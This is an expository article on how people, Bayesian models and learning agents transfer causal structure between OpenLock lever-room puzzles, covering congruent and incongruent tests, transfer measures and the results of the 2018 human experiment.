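# Transfer of learned task structure to environments with new layouts, extra components or changed rules

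## The lever-room task and the difference between structure and surface

An agent transfers learned task structure when it learns how the parts of one environment depend on one another and uses that knowledge in a new environment. The agent may be a person, a Bayesian model, a neural network trained by reward or a language model. Success in a single environment is weak evidence of what the agent has learned there. Someone who opens the same combination lock every morning may understand the mechanism or only remember the numbers, and an observer cannot tell which until the lock changes. Researchers therefore change the environment and measure how fast the agent learns the new one.

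Much of the evidence comes from one task, OpenLock. Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Human Causal Transfer* to compare people with reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which actions bring reward.

### The room and its rules

OpenLock is a virtual escape room on a flat display. A robot arm sits in the middle with seven levers around it, and the room has one locked door. The player clicks on a lever to make the arm push it outward or pull it inward. All the levers start in the pulled position and only pushes help, but the player isn't told this. A black circle on the door marks it as locked. Once the right levers have moved, the circle disappears, and the player can click a green button to make the arm push the door open.

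Three or four of the seven levers are grey. These are the active levers, which are connected to the lock. The rest are white. Players also have to discover that the white levers are inactive, but this is not hard because they never move. A grey lever doesn't move either if the player pushes it out of order, and the failed push still uses up an action.

Each attempt consists of three actions, just enough for two levers and the door. The room then resets, whether or not the door opened. The player has 30 attempts per room and must find every action sequence that opens the door. A window on the screen shows how many solutions and attempts remain.

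Clearing a room is weak evidence that a player understood it, because trial and error can also succeed. The number of attempts is more informative. There are 196 ways to push or pull two levers in succession and then try the door. But once a player knows to ignore the white levers and to push rather than pull, only six ordered pairs remain in a room with three grey levers, and twelve in a room with four. Trying every pair takes far fewer than 30 attempts.

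### Four structures

The rooms follow two patterns. In a common-cause room (CC), one particular lever has to be pushed first. It unlocks all the other grey levers, and any one of those then unlocks the door. In a common-effect room (CE), any of several levers can be pushed first, and each unlocks the same second lever, which unlocks the door. Each pattern has a version with three active levers (CC3 and CE3) and one with four (CC4 and CE4). In the table, L0 is the lever that every solution shares.

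| Room | What unlocks what | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| CC3 | L0 unlocks L1 and L2; either of these unlocks the door | L0, L1, door<br>L0, L2, door |
| CE3 | L1 and L2 each unlock L0; L0 unlocks the door | L1, L0, door<br>L2, L0, door |
| CC4 | L0 unlocks L1, L2 and L3; any of these unlocks the door | L0, L1, door<br>L0, L2, door<br>L0, L3, door |
| CE4 | L1, L2 and L3 each unlock L0; L0 unlocks the door | L1, L0, door<br>L2, L0, door<br>L3, L0, door |

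CC and CE differ only in whether the shared lever is pushed first or second. Swapping the two lever pushes in each CC3 solution gives the solutions for CE3. CC3 and CE3 have the same number of levers and the same number of solutions, and all the solutions are the same length.

The names come from the study of causal reasoning, and Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Before Generalizing*, give everyday cases of both. A power strip that fails and takes a lamp, a laptop and a television down with it is a common cause. A phone that opens by fingerprint, face or passcode has a common effect. The lever rooms fit these names only in their first half, because in a CC room the branches meet again at the door. (Xiang and colleagues also describe their rooms as having three active levers, but the solutions they list use four, so the rooms are CC4 and CE4.)

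The task requires every solution because a single one does not show whether a three-lever room is CC3 or CE3. Suppose a player has found that pushing A and then B opens the door, and call the remaining grey lever C. If the room is CC3, the shared lever is A, and the missing solution is A then C. If it is CE3, the shared lever is B, and the missing solution is C then B. Edmonds, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Theory-based Causal Transfer*, point out that one solution is only a causal chain, and Edmonds, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Decomposing Human Causal Learning*, add that a CC or CE pattern consists in what several chains share. A player who remembers failed tries may know more than the solution alone shows. Pushing C first would identify the room, since C moves at once in the CE3 room and stays put in the CC3 room.

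The requirement also penalises an agent that memorises one winning sequence and keeps repeating it. *Theory-based Causal Transfer* (2020) notes this in its supplement, along with the possibility that an agent could still succeed by memorising all the possible settings of the task. Memorising the settings can only work if the agent meets the same rooms repeatedly.

### Structure, surface, role and schema

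In one CC3 room, the lever that must be pushed first might be at the upper left, with the other two grey levers at the bottom and on the right. In the next room, the first lever might be at the bottom, with the other two in new positions as well. Memorizing "upper left, bottom, door" would help only in the first room, but the rule "find the lever that has to go first, then push either of the others" works in both.

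The two rooms share a **structure**, the pattern of causal dependence among their components, regardless of how the components look or where they are. The **surface** is everything that can change while the structure stays the same. In the original rooms this is mainly the positions of the levers, and in the version by Xiang and colleagues it includes colours and labels.

Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, count a feature as structural if it plays a causal part in reaching the goal and as a surface feature if it does not. By this criterion, moving a lever to the opposite side of the room is a surface change however different the room then looks, while reversing which of two levers unlocks the other is a structural change even if the screen looks the same.

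Colour belongs to the surface, because painting a lever blue would not alter the lock. Yet in the original rooms every grey lever is active and every white one is inactive, so colour is a reliable clue from one room to the next. A player who has learned only to leave the white levers alone has learned something useful for the next room, but not the structure. Edmonds and colleagues allow for this by separating "instance-level" learning, about which objects and features go with visible changes, from "abstract-level" learning, about the pattern of the task. Any improvement between rooms may come from a mixture of the two.

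A **role** is a component's place in the structure. In a CC3 room, L0 has the role of the lever that must go first, while L1 and L2 share a role and are interchangeable. When the layout changes, the roles stay the same but different levers fill them, so a player who already knows the structure has much less to work out. In a CC4 room with four grey levers in view, the player only has to find out which one is L0. The player can push three of them in turn. The first one that moves is L0, and if none moves, L0 is the fourth. In a CE4 room, the player can also push three levers in turn. If the first lever pushed doesn't move, it is L0. Otherwise, L0 is the lever that makes the black circle vanish, or the fourth lever if none of the three does.

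One attempt is therefore enough to identify the roles. Edmonds and colleagues likewise conclude that an optimal player needs at most N + 1 attempts in a room with N solutions, one to identify the roles and one for each solution. An optimal player therefore needs at most three attempts in a three-lever room, which has two solutions, and four in a four-lever room, which has three.

A **schema** is the learner's representation of a structure, with the roles not yet assigned to particular objects. "One lever first, then any of the others, then the door" is a schema for CC rooms. Once the player has worked out which lever is which, the schema becomes a plan for one room, which Edmonds and colleagues call an "instantiated schema". The word goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider, who used it in 1958 for the way people organise events into causes and effects. Papers on OpenLock tend to use "causal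 schema" both for the mechanism of the lock and for the player's theory of it. These are better kept apart because a room has its structure whether or not anyone has worked it out, and a player can enter a room with a schema that does not fit it.

### Three ways to change a room

The mildest change is a new layout, in which the grey levers are in different positions but the structure stays the same. A test that changes only the surface in this way is a test of new-layout transfer. In OpenLock, the layout changes every time the player moves to another room, and the supplement to *Theory-based Causal Transfer* lists six layouts with three active levers and five layouts with four.

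The experimenter can also add a component while keeping the kind of structure, by moving the player from CC3 to CC4 or from CE3 to CE4, which is called congruent transfer. The extra lever takes an existing role. In a CC room it is another lever that opens the door after the first has moved, and in a CE room it is another that can go first. How easily a schema extends to the new room depends on how the learner has worded it. "One lever, then any other grey one" applies to CC4 unchanged, while "one lever, then either of two" needs a small change.

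Finally, the structure itself can change. In incongruent transfer, the player goes from CC3 to CE4 or from CE3 to CC4. The shared lever now comes at the other end of the sequence, so a player who assigns the roles as before will look for the wrong thing. This test also adds a lever to the room. The original design has no step from CC3 to CE3, which would reverse the structure without changing the number of levers. Isolating the effect of the reversal therefore requires comparing players who enter the same four-lever room after different training, such as CE4 after either CE3 or CC3. Both groups face the extra lever, but only the players trained on CC3 face a new kind of structure.

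Nobody announces any of this to the player. Even when the rule carries over unchanged, the player has to find that out.

### Where the ideas come from

The contrast between learning particular responses and learning a structure is much older than OpenLock. In the 1980s several psychologists proposed that people learn about causes in the way animals learn in conditioning experiments, by strengthening associations between cues and outcomes. The standard model of such learning, which Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972, gives each cue *i* an associative strength *V*ᵢ and adjusts it after each trial on which the cue appears:

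Δ*V*ᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − Σ*V*)

Here λ is the strength that the outcome on that trial can support, Σ*V* is the prediction from all the cues present, and αᵢ and β are learning rates for the cue and the outcome. The bracketed term is the prediction error, and learning stops when it reaches zero. The rule explains blocking. A rat that has learned to expect a shock after a tone learns almost nothing about a light later presented with the tone, because the tone already predicts the shock and leaves no error to learn from.

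The formula treats a cue the same way whether the cue is a cause of the outcome or an effect of it. Waldmann and Holyoak (1992), in *Predictive and Diagnostic Learning Within Causal Models*, tested whether people do the same. If smoking already explains a case of heart disease, there is less reason to think that coffee drinking, which tends to go with smoking, is also a cause. But a disease that causes fever can also cause a rash, so learning that it causes one is no reason to doubt that it causes the other. Waldmann and Holyoak had people learn from cues described either as possible causes of a common effect or as possible effects of a common cause. They concluded that causes compete and effects need not, and that people therefore learn within a causal model whose links run from cause to effect. Shanks and Lopez (1996), in *Causal order does not affect cue selection in human associative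 learning*, found flaws in the procedure and defended the associative account with their own experiments. Waldmann (2000), in *Competition Among Causes But Not Effects in Predictive and Diagnostic Learning*, replied with four more experiments in favour of causal models.

The dispute matters for the lever rooms because each kind of learning gives the learner different knowledge. An association with the upper-left lever is useless once that lever has a different role. Edmonds and colleagues regard reinforcement learning as a modern relative of associative learning, which is one reason they chose to compare it with people.

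The idea of a schema that a learner can take from one problem to another comes from research on analogy. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads to it, so the general sends small groups along many roads at once. The readers then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when a beam strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. The fortress and the tumour have little in common on the surface, but they play the same role, and so, for the most part, do the army and the rays. Changing the structure would spoil the analogy. In Holyoak and Koh's example, the hospital has only one source of rays, so the general's plan no longer helps.

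Three years later, Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, studied what would lead people to learn the general principle from such a story. Summarising a single story helped little, as did an explicit statement of the principle. But people who read two analogous stories and described how they were alike often formed a schema of the shared solution as a by-product, and the better the schema, the better they did on the new problem. The second story could be about a fire chief whose crew throws many buckets of water at a blaze from all sides, as Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) recount in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*. They also separate two steps that success on the new problem may not distinguish, noticing that the old story is relevant and applying it. People can often apply the story after a hint even when they had not noticed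 its relevance.

The shared structure is much easier to notice in OpenLock than in these stories. Every room has the same arm, the same door and the same kind of levers, so the rooms differ from each other far less than the general's problem differs from the doctor's. Learning the structure takes more work, however, because a player has to discover it by acting on the room, three moves at a time, while Gick and Holyoak's readers found the solution written out in the story.

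## How congruent and incongruent tests tell a learned rule from a memorised case

A player who clears a CC4 room quickly after practising in several CC3 rooms may have carried over only the knowledge that grey levers matter and need a push. To find out whether the player also carried over the structure, an experimenter can give two groups the same training and test one of them in a room where the trained structure is wrong.

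### The six groups

In their 2018 experiment, Edmonds and colleagues randomly assigned 240 students to six groups of 40. Four groups played six three-lever rooms, either all CC3 or all CE3, and then one four-lever room. The two baseline groups played only five four-lever rooms, either all CC4 or all CE4.

| Training | Test in CC4 | Test in CE4 |
|---|---|---|
| Six CC3 rooms | congruent | incongruent |
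| Six CE3 rooms | incongruent | congruent |
| No three-lever rooms | CC4 baseline | CE4 baseline |

The most useful comparison is down a column, between the two trained groups that enter the same kind of room. If the incongruent group needs more attempts, the difference is the congruent-incongruent gap ("the gap").

The baseline group is needed to say where a gap comes from. Let C, I and B be the average attempts of the congruent, incongruent and baseline groups in the same kind of room. Then

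I − C = (B − C) + (I − B)

The first bracket is the positive transfer from congruent training, and the second is the negative transfer from incongruent training. A gap of six attempts could arise entirely because congruent training helps, entirely because incongruent training harms, or because both help by different amounts, for instance if congruent training saves eight attempts and incongruent training saves two.

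### What four learners would do

If a learner stores only the action sequences that opened earlier rooms, those sequences are no better than random pushes in a new layout. Some may still work by chance, because seven lever positions allow only 42 ordered pairs and six training rooms supply twelve solutions. Such successes are equally likely after congruent and incongruent training, provided the experimenter chooses layouts that don't favour one group. This learner therefore shows little or no gain from training, and no difference between the congruent and incongruent groups.

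A second learner knows that only grey levers matter and that they must be pushed, but not in what order. In a four-lever room, it has 12 pairs to try instead of 196 sequences. If a learner tries *n* sequences in random order without repeating any, and *k* of them are solutions, it finds the last solution on average at try *k*(*n* + 1)/(*k* + 1). With three solutions, that is 9.75 attempts for 12 pairs and about 148 for 196 sequences, far past the limit of 30. The second learner therefore does much better than one that starts from nothing, but its gain is the same after CC3 as after CE3, because it can learn about grey levers equally well in both kinds of training room. Edmonds and colleagues confirmed this prediction with a version of their Bayesian model that could not learn structure, which showed no significant gap in either room.

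The third learner has the schema and never gives it up. After CC3 training, it looks for one lever to push first and expects every other grey lever to work second. In a CC4 room this is right, and the learner needs at most four attempts. In a CE4 room it settles on a lever that moves when pushed first. Pushing one of the other three levers next opens the door, which gives the learner one solution. The remaining solutions start with different levers, so the learner keeps repeating failed pairs until it runs out of attempts.

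A fourth learner has the same schema but drops it when the room does not fit it. It does as well as the third in the congruent room, and in the incongruent room it loses some time before recovering.

| What the learner carries over | Congruent room | Incongruent room | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions of old rooms | no real gain | no real gain | none |
| "Push grey levers" | about 10 attempts | about 10 attempts | none |
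| A schema it never revises | 3 or 4 attempts | one solution, then stuck | very large |
| A schema it revises | 3 or 4 attempts | a little slower | small |

The second learner is why a gain over baseline is poor evidence of structure learning. *Learning Patterns and Abstractions from Perceptual Sequences* (2025) reports that people trained on one abstract pattern, or motif, recalled sequences built on a different motif better than a control group did. The study's computational model, which learned motifs, did slightly worse on the different motif than its control did. Something besides the motif must have helped the people, perhaps practice at memorising sequences.

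Bond and Taylor (2017), in *Structural Learning in a Visuomotor Adaptation Task Is Explicitly Accessible*, used the same logic outside the lever rooms. Their participants slid a pen across a tablet to steer a cursor to a target. One group practised with rotations, which send the cursor off at an angle, another with gains, which change how far it travels, and a third with no distortion. All three then met a new rotation of 60 degrees. The group trained on rotations learned faster than the other two, and the group trained on gains got no such benefit. If practice had taught only a general habit of aiming away from the target, both trained groups should have beaten the untrained one.

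The gap shows that the learner carried over something specific to the trained structure, but not what form it took. A player might leave the CC3 rooms with only the habit "when something works, keep the first lever and change the second". That habit would also produce a gap, even if the player had no idea that one lever unlocks another.

### What a player can infer from one attempt

The size of the gap that a learner of the fourth kind should show depends on how quickly a player can discover a room's structure. That speed is easy to calculate for a player who already knows to push grey levers.

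Suppose the player enters a four-lever room and pushes two different grey levers at random. The shared lever L0 has to come first in a CC4 room and second in a CE4 room, and each of these happens in three of the twelve ordered pairs. The first pair therefore unlocks the door with probability 3/12 under either structure, so a player who succeeds at once has a solution but no new evidence about the structure.

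If both levers move and the door stays locked, the room cannot be CC4, because in CC4 only L0 can move first, and any second lever then unlocks the door. In a CE4 room, this outcome has probability 1/2. There is a 3/4 chance that the first lever is one of the three that move, and then a 2/3 chance that the second is one of the two wrong ones.

The first lever may also stay put. In a CC4 room three of the four levers do so when pushed first, and in a CE4 room only L0 does, so the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. Suppose that the player comes from CC3 training and believes with probability 0.9 that the new room is a CC room too. Bayes' rule gives the belief after the failed push:

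P(CC | no movement) = (0.9 × 3/4) / (0.9 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 1/4) ≈ 0.96

If the room is in fact CE4, the player has become more confident of the wrong structure by reasoning correctly.

The mistake doesn't last, provided that the player pushes a second grey lever. In a CE4 room the stuck lever is L0 and any other lever will move. In a CC4 room the next lever moves only if it happens to be L0, which has a probability of 1/3. Seeing it move takes the player's belief back to exactly 0.9. If the second lever stays put as well, the room must be CC4, since a CE4 room has only one lever that can fail on the first push. These are all the possible outcomes of two pushes:

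| Outcome | Probability in CC4 | Probability in CE4 | Belief in CC, starting at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both levers move, door unlocks | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.9 |
| Both levers move, door stays locked | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| First stays put, second moves | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.9 |
| Neither moves | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Two pushes either settle the question or leave the belief unchanged, each with probability 1/2. The result in the second row overturns any prior belief short of certainty.

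Real players may be less strict, because they don't know that the locks always work and a click can miss. If a player assumes a one-in-twenty chance that two levers move and the door stays locked in a CC room, the same evidence lowers the belief only from 0.9 to about 0.47. Such a player might reasonably try the CC plan again.

### Why the wrong schema costs an ideal player so little

The schema matters most just after the player finds the first solution. Suppose the player has opened the door with A and then B, and the other grey levers are C and D. As in a three-lever room, a player who expects CC next tries A then C, while one who expects CE tries C then B. A player with the correct schema finds the two remaining solutions in two attempts.

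If the player who expects CC is in a CE4 room, A and C both move but the door stays locked. That rules out CC, so B must be the shared lever, and the player can finish by pushing C then B, and D then B. The player who expects CE in a CC4 room pushes C first and sees that it doesn't move, which rules out CE. Each player loses exactly one attempt to the wrong schema.

If the first pair fails, the wrong schema need not set the player back even that much. The player still has one action left and, since the door is locked, can best use it to push a third grey lever. For example, suppose the first lever stayed put and the second moved, which happens equally often in both rooms. In a CC4 room the second lever is L0, so the third push makes the black circle vanish. In a CE4 room the first lever is L0, and the circle stays. The third push resolves the other cases too. After a failed first attempt,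 an ideal player therefore knows the structure and every lever's role, whatever schema they started with, and needs three more attempts to carry out the three solutions.

An ideal player with the right schema therefore needs three attempts if the first pair is lucky and four otherwise, an average of 3.75. An ideal player with the wrong schema always needs four, so the right schema saves only a quarter of an attempt on average. A player with no initial preference between CC and CE averages 3.875.

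The size of the gap therefore doesn't measure how well someone has learned the structure. A gap of several attempts appears only if the player holds on to the wrong schema or makes poor use of the feedback. If there is no gap and both groups take about ten attempts, they have probably learned no structure. If both take about four, they may have learned it perfectly and revised it at once, or they may reason so well that they hardly needed the training. A four-lever room is too small to tell these last two explanations apart. The experimenter would need a room with more levers or less feedback, where working out the structure from scratch takes longer.

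### Measuring transfer

The basic measure is the number of attempts a player needs to find every solution, capped at 30 because the room ends then. A player who has found two solutions by that point and one who has found none would both score 30. For their artificial agents, Edmonds and colleagues also report the share of solutions found, which distinguishes these cases.

Leaving out people who fail is riskier. For their 2019 analysis of the three-lever rooms, Edmonds and colleagues removed everyone who did not finish every room, 24 of the 80 participants in each condition. This makes sense for studying how successful players improve, but in an incongruent test it would exclude the players who keep using the old schema until their attempts run out, and so make the gap look smaller than it is.

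The same analysis counts the attempts for each successive solution, which Xiang and colleagues also do and call the "marginal discovery cost". The learner that knows only about grey levers needs 3.25 attempts on average for each of the first three solutions. A learner who has grasped the structure should need about one attempt for each solution after the first. A sharp fall in attempts after the first solution is a sign that the player is using structure, but the player may have worked it out in that room. The fall has to be sharper than in the baseline group to show that the player learned the structure in training.

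The first solution is harder to interpret. An ideal player who knows about grey levers finds it on the first attempt one time in four and on the second attempt otherwise. That holds with the right schema, the wrong one or none, so all of the schema's benefit to an ideal player comes later. A schema may help real players from the start by guiding what they look for, but practice with the controls and colours would also make the first solution faster. Xiang and colleagues treat a faster first solution as a sign that knowledge of structure guides exploration from the outset, yet they tested only transfer to rooms with the same structure. Without an incongruent group, they cannot separate the effect of a schema from that of general know-how.

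Xiang and colleagues express transfer as an improvement ratio, the attempts saved divided by the baseline attempts. A fall from 20 attempts to 15 is an improvement of 25%. The ratio allows comparison between learners with different baselines, but it favours those who need more attempts at baseline. Finding three solutions takes at least three attempts, so a learner with a baseline of four attempts can improve by at most 25%, while a learner with a baseline of 20 can improve by up to 85%.

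Research on reinforcement learning has a wider set of measures. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, describe five:

- **Jumpstart** is the improvement in performance at the very beginning of the new task, before the agent has learned anything there.
- **Asymptotic performance** is the level that the agent finally reaches.
- **Total reward** is the area under the learning curve.
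- **Transfer ratio** is the area gained through transfer divided by the area without transfer.
- **Time to threshold** is how long the agent takes to reach a level of performance fixed in advance.

Each measure of transfer can mislead if used alone. Jumpstart does not measure learning in the new task. Two agents may reach the same final performance although one needed far more experience, and it can be hard to tell when an agent has stopped improving. The transfer ratio changes if the experimenter adds a constant to every reward, even though the agents behave as before. A later survey, *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), uses the same name for a different measure, the ratio of final performance with transfer to final performance without it. Time to threshold depends on a threshold that may be arbitrary. Taylor and Stone recommend using several measures together.

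In the lever rooms, jumpstart and time to threshold separate learners that a single score would mix up. The threshold can be based on an ideal player, who clears a four-lever room within four attempts. In a series of CE4 rooms after CC3 training, a learner that never revises its schema does badly in every room. A learner that revises slowly may do just as badly in the first room, so it has no better jumpstart, but it reaches the threshold a few rooms later. The human experiment could not distinguish these two learners, because each trained participant had only one test room.

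The choice of measure also affects comparisons between people and machines. The people's scores come from their first and only transfer room, so they are close to a jumpstart measure. For the reinforcement-learning agents, the tables in the supplement by Edmonds and colleagues average attempts over the last 30 rooms, after many passes through the test rooms, which is closer to asymptotic performance. Both kinds of score should be read alongside learning curves, because an agent could start badly and end well, or start ahead of untrained agents that later catch up.

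Another choice is whether to measure only the time spent on the new task or the total time, including earlier tasks. Taylor and Stone draw this distinction, and *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) calls the two options the weak and strong transfer settings, respectively. Total time is the right measure for deciding whether easy rooms are worthwhile preparation for hard ones, but only the time in the new room matters for finding out what a learner took from its training.

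### The controls a convincing test needs

The congruent and incongruent groups have had the same amount of practice, so practice alone cannot produce a gap between them. Comparisons with the baseline group are harder to interpret. In its first room, the baseline group is still learning what the levers do, while the trained groups have already had six rooms of practice, so even the incongruent group may appear to benefit from its training. By its fifth room, the baseline group has had four rooms of practice with exactly the structure and number of levers that the test uses, so useful training may appear harmful when compared with that room. A baseline matched for practice would need six earlier rooms that teach the controls and colours without teaching either structure.

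Rooms with a single solution might serve as unrelated training, since one solution fits CC and CE equally well. The original design has no group trained on such rooms, but adding one would also help to explain negative transfer. If incongruent training leaves people slower than untrained players, the cause may be the wrong schema, tiredness or the expectation that every room has two solutions. The unrelated-training group would share the tiredness and some of the rigid habits but not the wrong schema, so only the incongruent group's extra slowness could be attributed to that schema. The control is imperfect because these players might come to expect one solution per room. The experimenter would therefore have to tell everyone how many solutions remain, as OpenLock already does.

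Unrelated training can also test whether a learner is drawing on memorised cases. Braun, Aertsen and colleagues (2009), in *Motor Task Variation Induces Structural Learning*, had people reach for targets while a display rotated the apparent position of their hand. The angle changed every eight reaches over 800 reaches, and the people then faced a fixed rotation of 60 degrees. They adapted faster than a group that had practised without distortion. But some of their practice had been at angles near 60 degrees, and they might have remembered it. A third group therefore had the same amount of practice at 60 degrees, mixed in with distortions that also stretched and sheared the view. These people had the 60-degree cases to remember, but no common rule covered all their training. They did worse than the rotation group, so memory of the 60-degree reaches cannot explain that group's advantage. In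 the first part of each movement, they also learned more slowly than the people who had practised without distortion.

A lever-room experiment also has to test transfer in both directions, because the two structures are not equally hard. CE4 was harder than CC4 for people, reinforcement-learning agents and the Bayesian model. If everyone trained on CC3 and then did worse in CE4 than in CC4, the cause might be the change of structure or just CE4's greater difficulty.

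Edmonds and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from the feedback. In a CC room, a wrong first push fails visibly, and after a correct one any other grey lever works. In a CE room, the first push usually succeeds, but the player can still go wrong on the second. The calculations above show that a random pair is equally likely to succeed in both rooms and that an ideal player needs the same number of attempts. If they are right about the feedback, the difficulty lies in how real players use it.

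Comparing two training groups in the same test room removes the difference between rooms, but the two kinds of training may not be equally useful in general. Suppose that the average number of attempts is the sum of a constant, an effect *a* of the training, an effect *b* of the test room, and a cost *c* that applies only when the structures differ. The gaps in the two test rooms are then

In CC4: *a*(CE3) − *a*(CC3) + *c*

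In CE4: *a*(CC3) − *a*(CE3) + *c*

The effect of the test room has dropped out of each line, and adding the lines cancels the training effects too, leaving 2*c*. Statisticians call this an interaction between training and test. Edmonds and colleagues tested for it in 2018 and found that people did better after congruent training in both kinds of room. When the researchers switched off the part of their Bayesian model that learns which levers respond, CC3 training helped the model most in both test rooms. Testing it only in CC4 would therefore have suggested that congruent training helped, while testing it only in CE4 would have suggested the reverse.

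Finally, the groups must perform equally well before the test. Edmonds and colleagues compared performance in the last training room between people who would be tested in CC4 and people who would be tested in CE4, and found no significant difference after either kind of training. Experiments with people have to rely on separate groups because a person who has learned to ignore the white levers cannot unlearn this for a second test. With artificial agents, the experimenter can test identical copies of one trained agent in both rooms, or compare a copy that keeps its memory with one whose memory has been wiped. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes the second comparison, between a "stateful" agent and a reset one, to isolate what accumulated experience contributes.

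## What people carry from room to room

In a 2018 experiment by Edmonds and colleagues, people who had practised in three-lever rooms cleared a four-lever room in fewer attempts if it had the structure they had practised. This was true in both CC4 and CE4, so the players must have carried over something specific to CC or CE. But their improvement was too large to come from the structure alone, so they probably also learned which levers to try and how to keep track of what had failed.

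### The results of the 2018 experiment

The 240 participants were undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, and most finished all their rooms in about 17 minutes. The two baseline groups improved steadily over their five four-lever rooms (F(4,75) = 40.16, p < 0.001), and the four trained groups improved over their six three-lever rooms (F(5,152) = 56.02, p < 0.001). F, like t below, compares a difference with the random variation in the scores, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect.

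Edmonds and colleagues also fitted an exponential curve to the training rooms. The median number of attempts shrank by a factor of 0.55 from one room to the next, and the mean by a factor of 0.74. The mean probably fell more slowly because a minority of players improved much less than the rest.

In the final four-lever room, the effect of the training depended on the structure of the test room (F(1,156) = 24.94, p < 0.001). This is the interaction that a convincing test needs, and the congruent group did better in each room:

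| Test room | Better training | t(78) | p | Gap in standard deviations | Gap in attempts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC4 | CC3 | 2.62 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 5 to 6 |
| CE4 | CE3 | 4.27 | < 0.001 | 0.95 | 8 to 10 |

With 40 people in each group, each gap in standard deviations is t × √(2/40). Xiang and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2026 and give standard deviations of 8 to 10 attempts for four-lever rooms, so the gaps can be roughly converted into attempts.

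According to the abstract of the 2018 paper, congruent training helped only with CC, the easier structure. But the paper's results show that it helped with both structures, and more with CE4.

Edmonds and colleagues removed 15 further people who did not complete a single room. This may have made the baseline groups look slightly better than they were, since trained players could avoid removal by completing any of six easier rooms that baseline players didn't get. But the effect can't be large, because even if all 15 came from the baseline groups, counting each as 30 attempts would raise the baseline average in the first room only from 20.7 to 22.1.

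### Why structure cannot explain the whole improvement

Xiang and colleagues found that the baseline groups made an average of 20.66 attempts in their first room, while the two groups with congruent training made 13.85, almost seven fewer (t(158) = 4.51, p < 0.001). An ideal player who already knows to push grey levers would save at most a quarter of an attempt by having the right schema instead of the wrong one.

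More than half of the saving came before the first solution. People needed 8.97 attempts to find the first solution without training and 4.99 after congruent training (t(145) = 3.82, p < 0.001). The schema makes no difference to an ideal player at this stage, so the roughly four attempts saved more likely came from knowledge that applies to every room.

Players find a solution much faster if they know which levers matter. A player who tries all 196 action sequences in random order needs about 49 attempts on average to find a first solution, while one who methodically tries only pairs of grey levers needs 3.25. Untrained players averaged 8.97, which suggests that they worked out much of what they needed to know about the levers while in the room. Trained players could use this knowledge from the start, but they still averaged more than 3.25 attempts, perhaps because they repeated failed pairs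 or spent some attempts exploring.

Memory matters even more for finding all three solutions. A player who only knows to push grey levers needs an average of 9.75 attempts if they remember which pairs they have tried, and 4 + 6 + 12 = 22 if they don't, ignoring the limit of 30. Practice in keeping track of tried pairs could save many attempts in a CC room or a CE room.

A schema also helps a forgetful player far more than an ideal one. After finding the first solution in a CC4 room, a forgetful player without a schema needs another 18 attempts on average. A forgetful player who knows to keep the first lever and vary the second has only three pairs to try, and needs an average of 4.5 attempts even without remembering which pairs they have tried. The same holds in a CE4 room for a player who keeps the second lever and varies the first. Imperfect memory could therefore explain why congruent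 training saved people several attempts, although it would save an ideal player almost none.

The incongruent groups had just as much practice with the levers, but they seem to have gained little from it overall. Adding the estimated gaps to the congruent average suggests they needed 20 to 22 attempts, about the same as untrained players in their first room. Their general know-how should have saved them several attempts, so something else must have added about as many, most likely the wrong schema.

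*Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a review that Edmonds co-wrote, states that people showed positive transfer in both congruent and incongruent rooms. The 2018 paper reports no test of the trained groups against the baseline groups, and the estimate above supports the claim only for congruent training. That estimate is an average over two rooms, though, so training could have helped in CC4 and hurt in CE4. The transfer from CC3 to CE4 was the hardest of the four for people.

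If general know-how speeds up the first solution and the schema speeds up the others, incongruent players should find their first solution about as quickly as congruent players but take longer to find the rest. Xiang and colleagues split the attempts by solution only for congruent training, so their analysis does not test this prediction.

Results from the three-lever rooms, which Edmonds and colleagues split by solution in 2019, give some support to the division. Players in CC3 rooms became significantly faster at finding the first solution after the first room (t(55) = 6.80, p < 0.001) and again after the second (t(55) = 2.52, p = 0.02). Players in CE3 rooms improved significantly after the first room (t(55) = 5.30, p < 0.001) and the third (t(55) = 2.19, p = 0.03). For the second solution, players improved significantly only after the first room, both in CC3 (t(55) = 4.40, p < 0.001) and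 in CE3 (t(55) = 2.36, p = 0.02).

People may have grasped the structure within a room or two and kept improving their search for longer. But a player who has found one solution in a three-lever room needs only one or two more attempts to find the other, so there is little left to improve. The analysis also covers only the 70% of players who completed all six rooms. The others may have grasped the structure later or not at all.

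Xiang and colleagues see signs of sudden insight even within a single room. Among the 52 baseline players who cleared their first room, the first solution took 7.37 attempts on average and the second only 3.65 more (t(51) = 4.31, p < 0.001). The researchers suggest that finding one solution reveals the structure and rules out whole classes of wrong guesses at once. Some players may well have had such an insight, but the averages can be explained without it. A methodical search that ignores the structure would take 3.25 attempts to find the second solution, slightly fewer than these players took. The drop could simply mean that players had learned to ignore the white levers by then.

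### Why common-effect rooms may be harder

With three levers, people found the two structures equally hard (F(1,158) = 0.11). With four levers, CE4 took more attempts than CC4 in the final room of the trained groups (F(1,158) = 17.14, p < 0.001). In the baseline groups, the difference over all five rooms narrowly missed significance (F(1,78) = 3.63, p = 0.06), but it was significant in the fifth room (t(78) = 2.00, p < 0.05).

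Xiang and colleagues nevertheless say that people, unlike language models, show no asymmetry. They rely on the baseline groups' first room, where 65% of players succeeded with each structure and the average number of attempts was 19.4 in CC4 and 22.0 in CE4 (t(78) = −1.27, p = 0.207). This is weak evidence that the structures are equally hard, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about one attempt in favour of CE4 to more than six in favour of CC4. The later rooms and the transfer results suggest a real difference.

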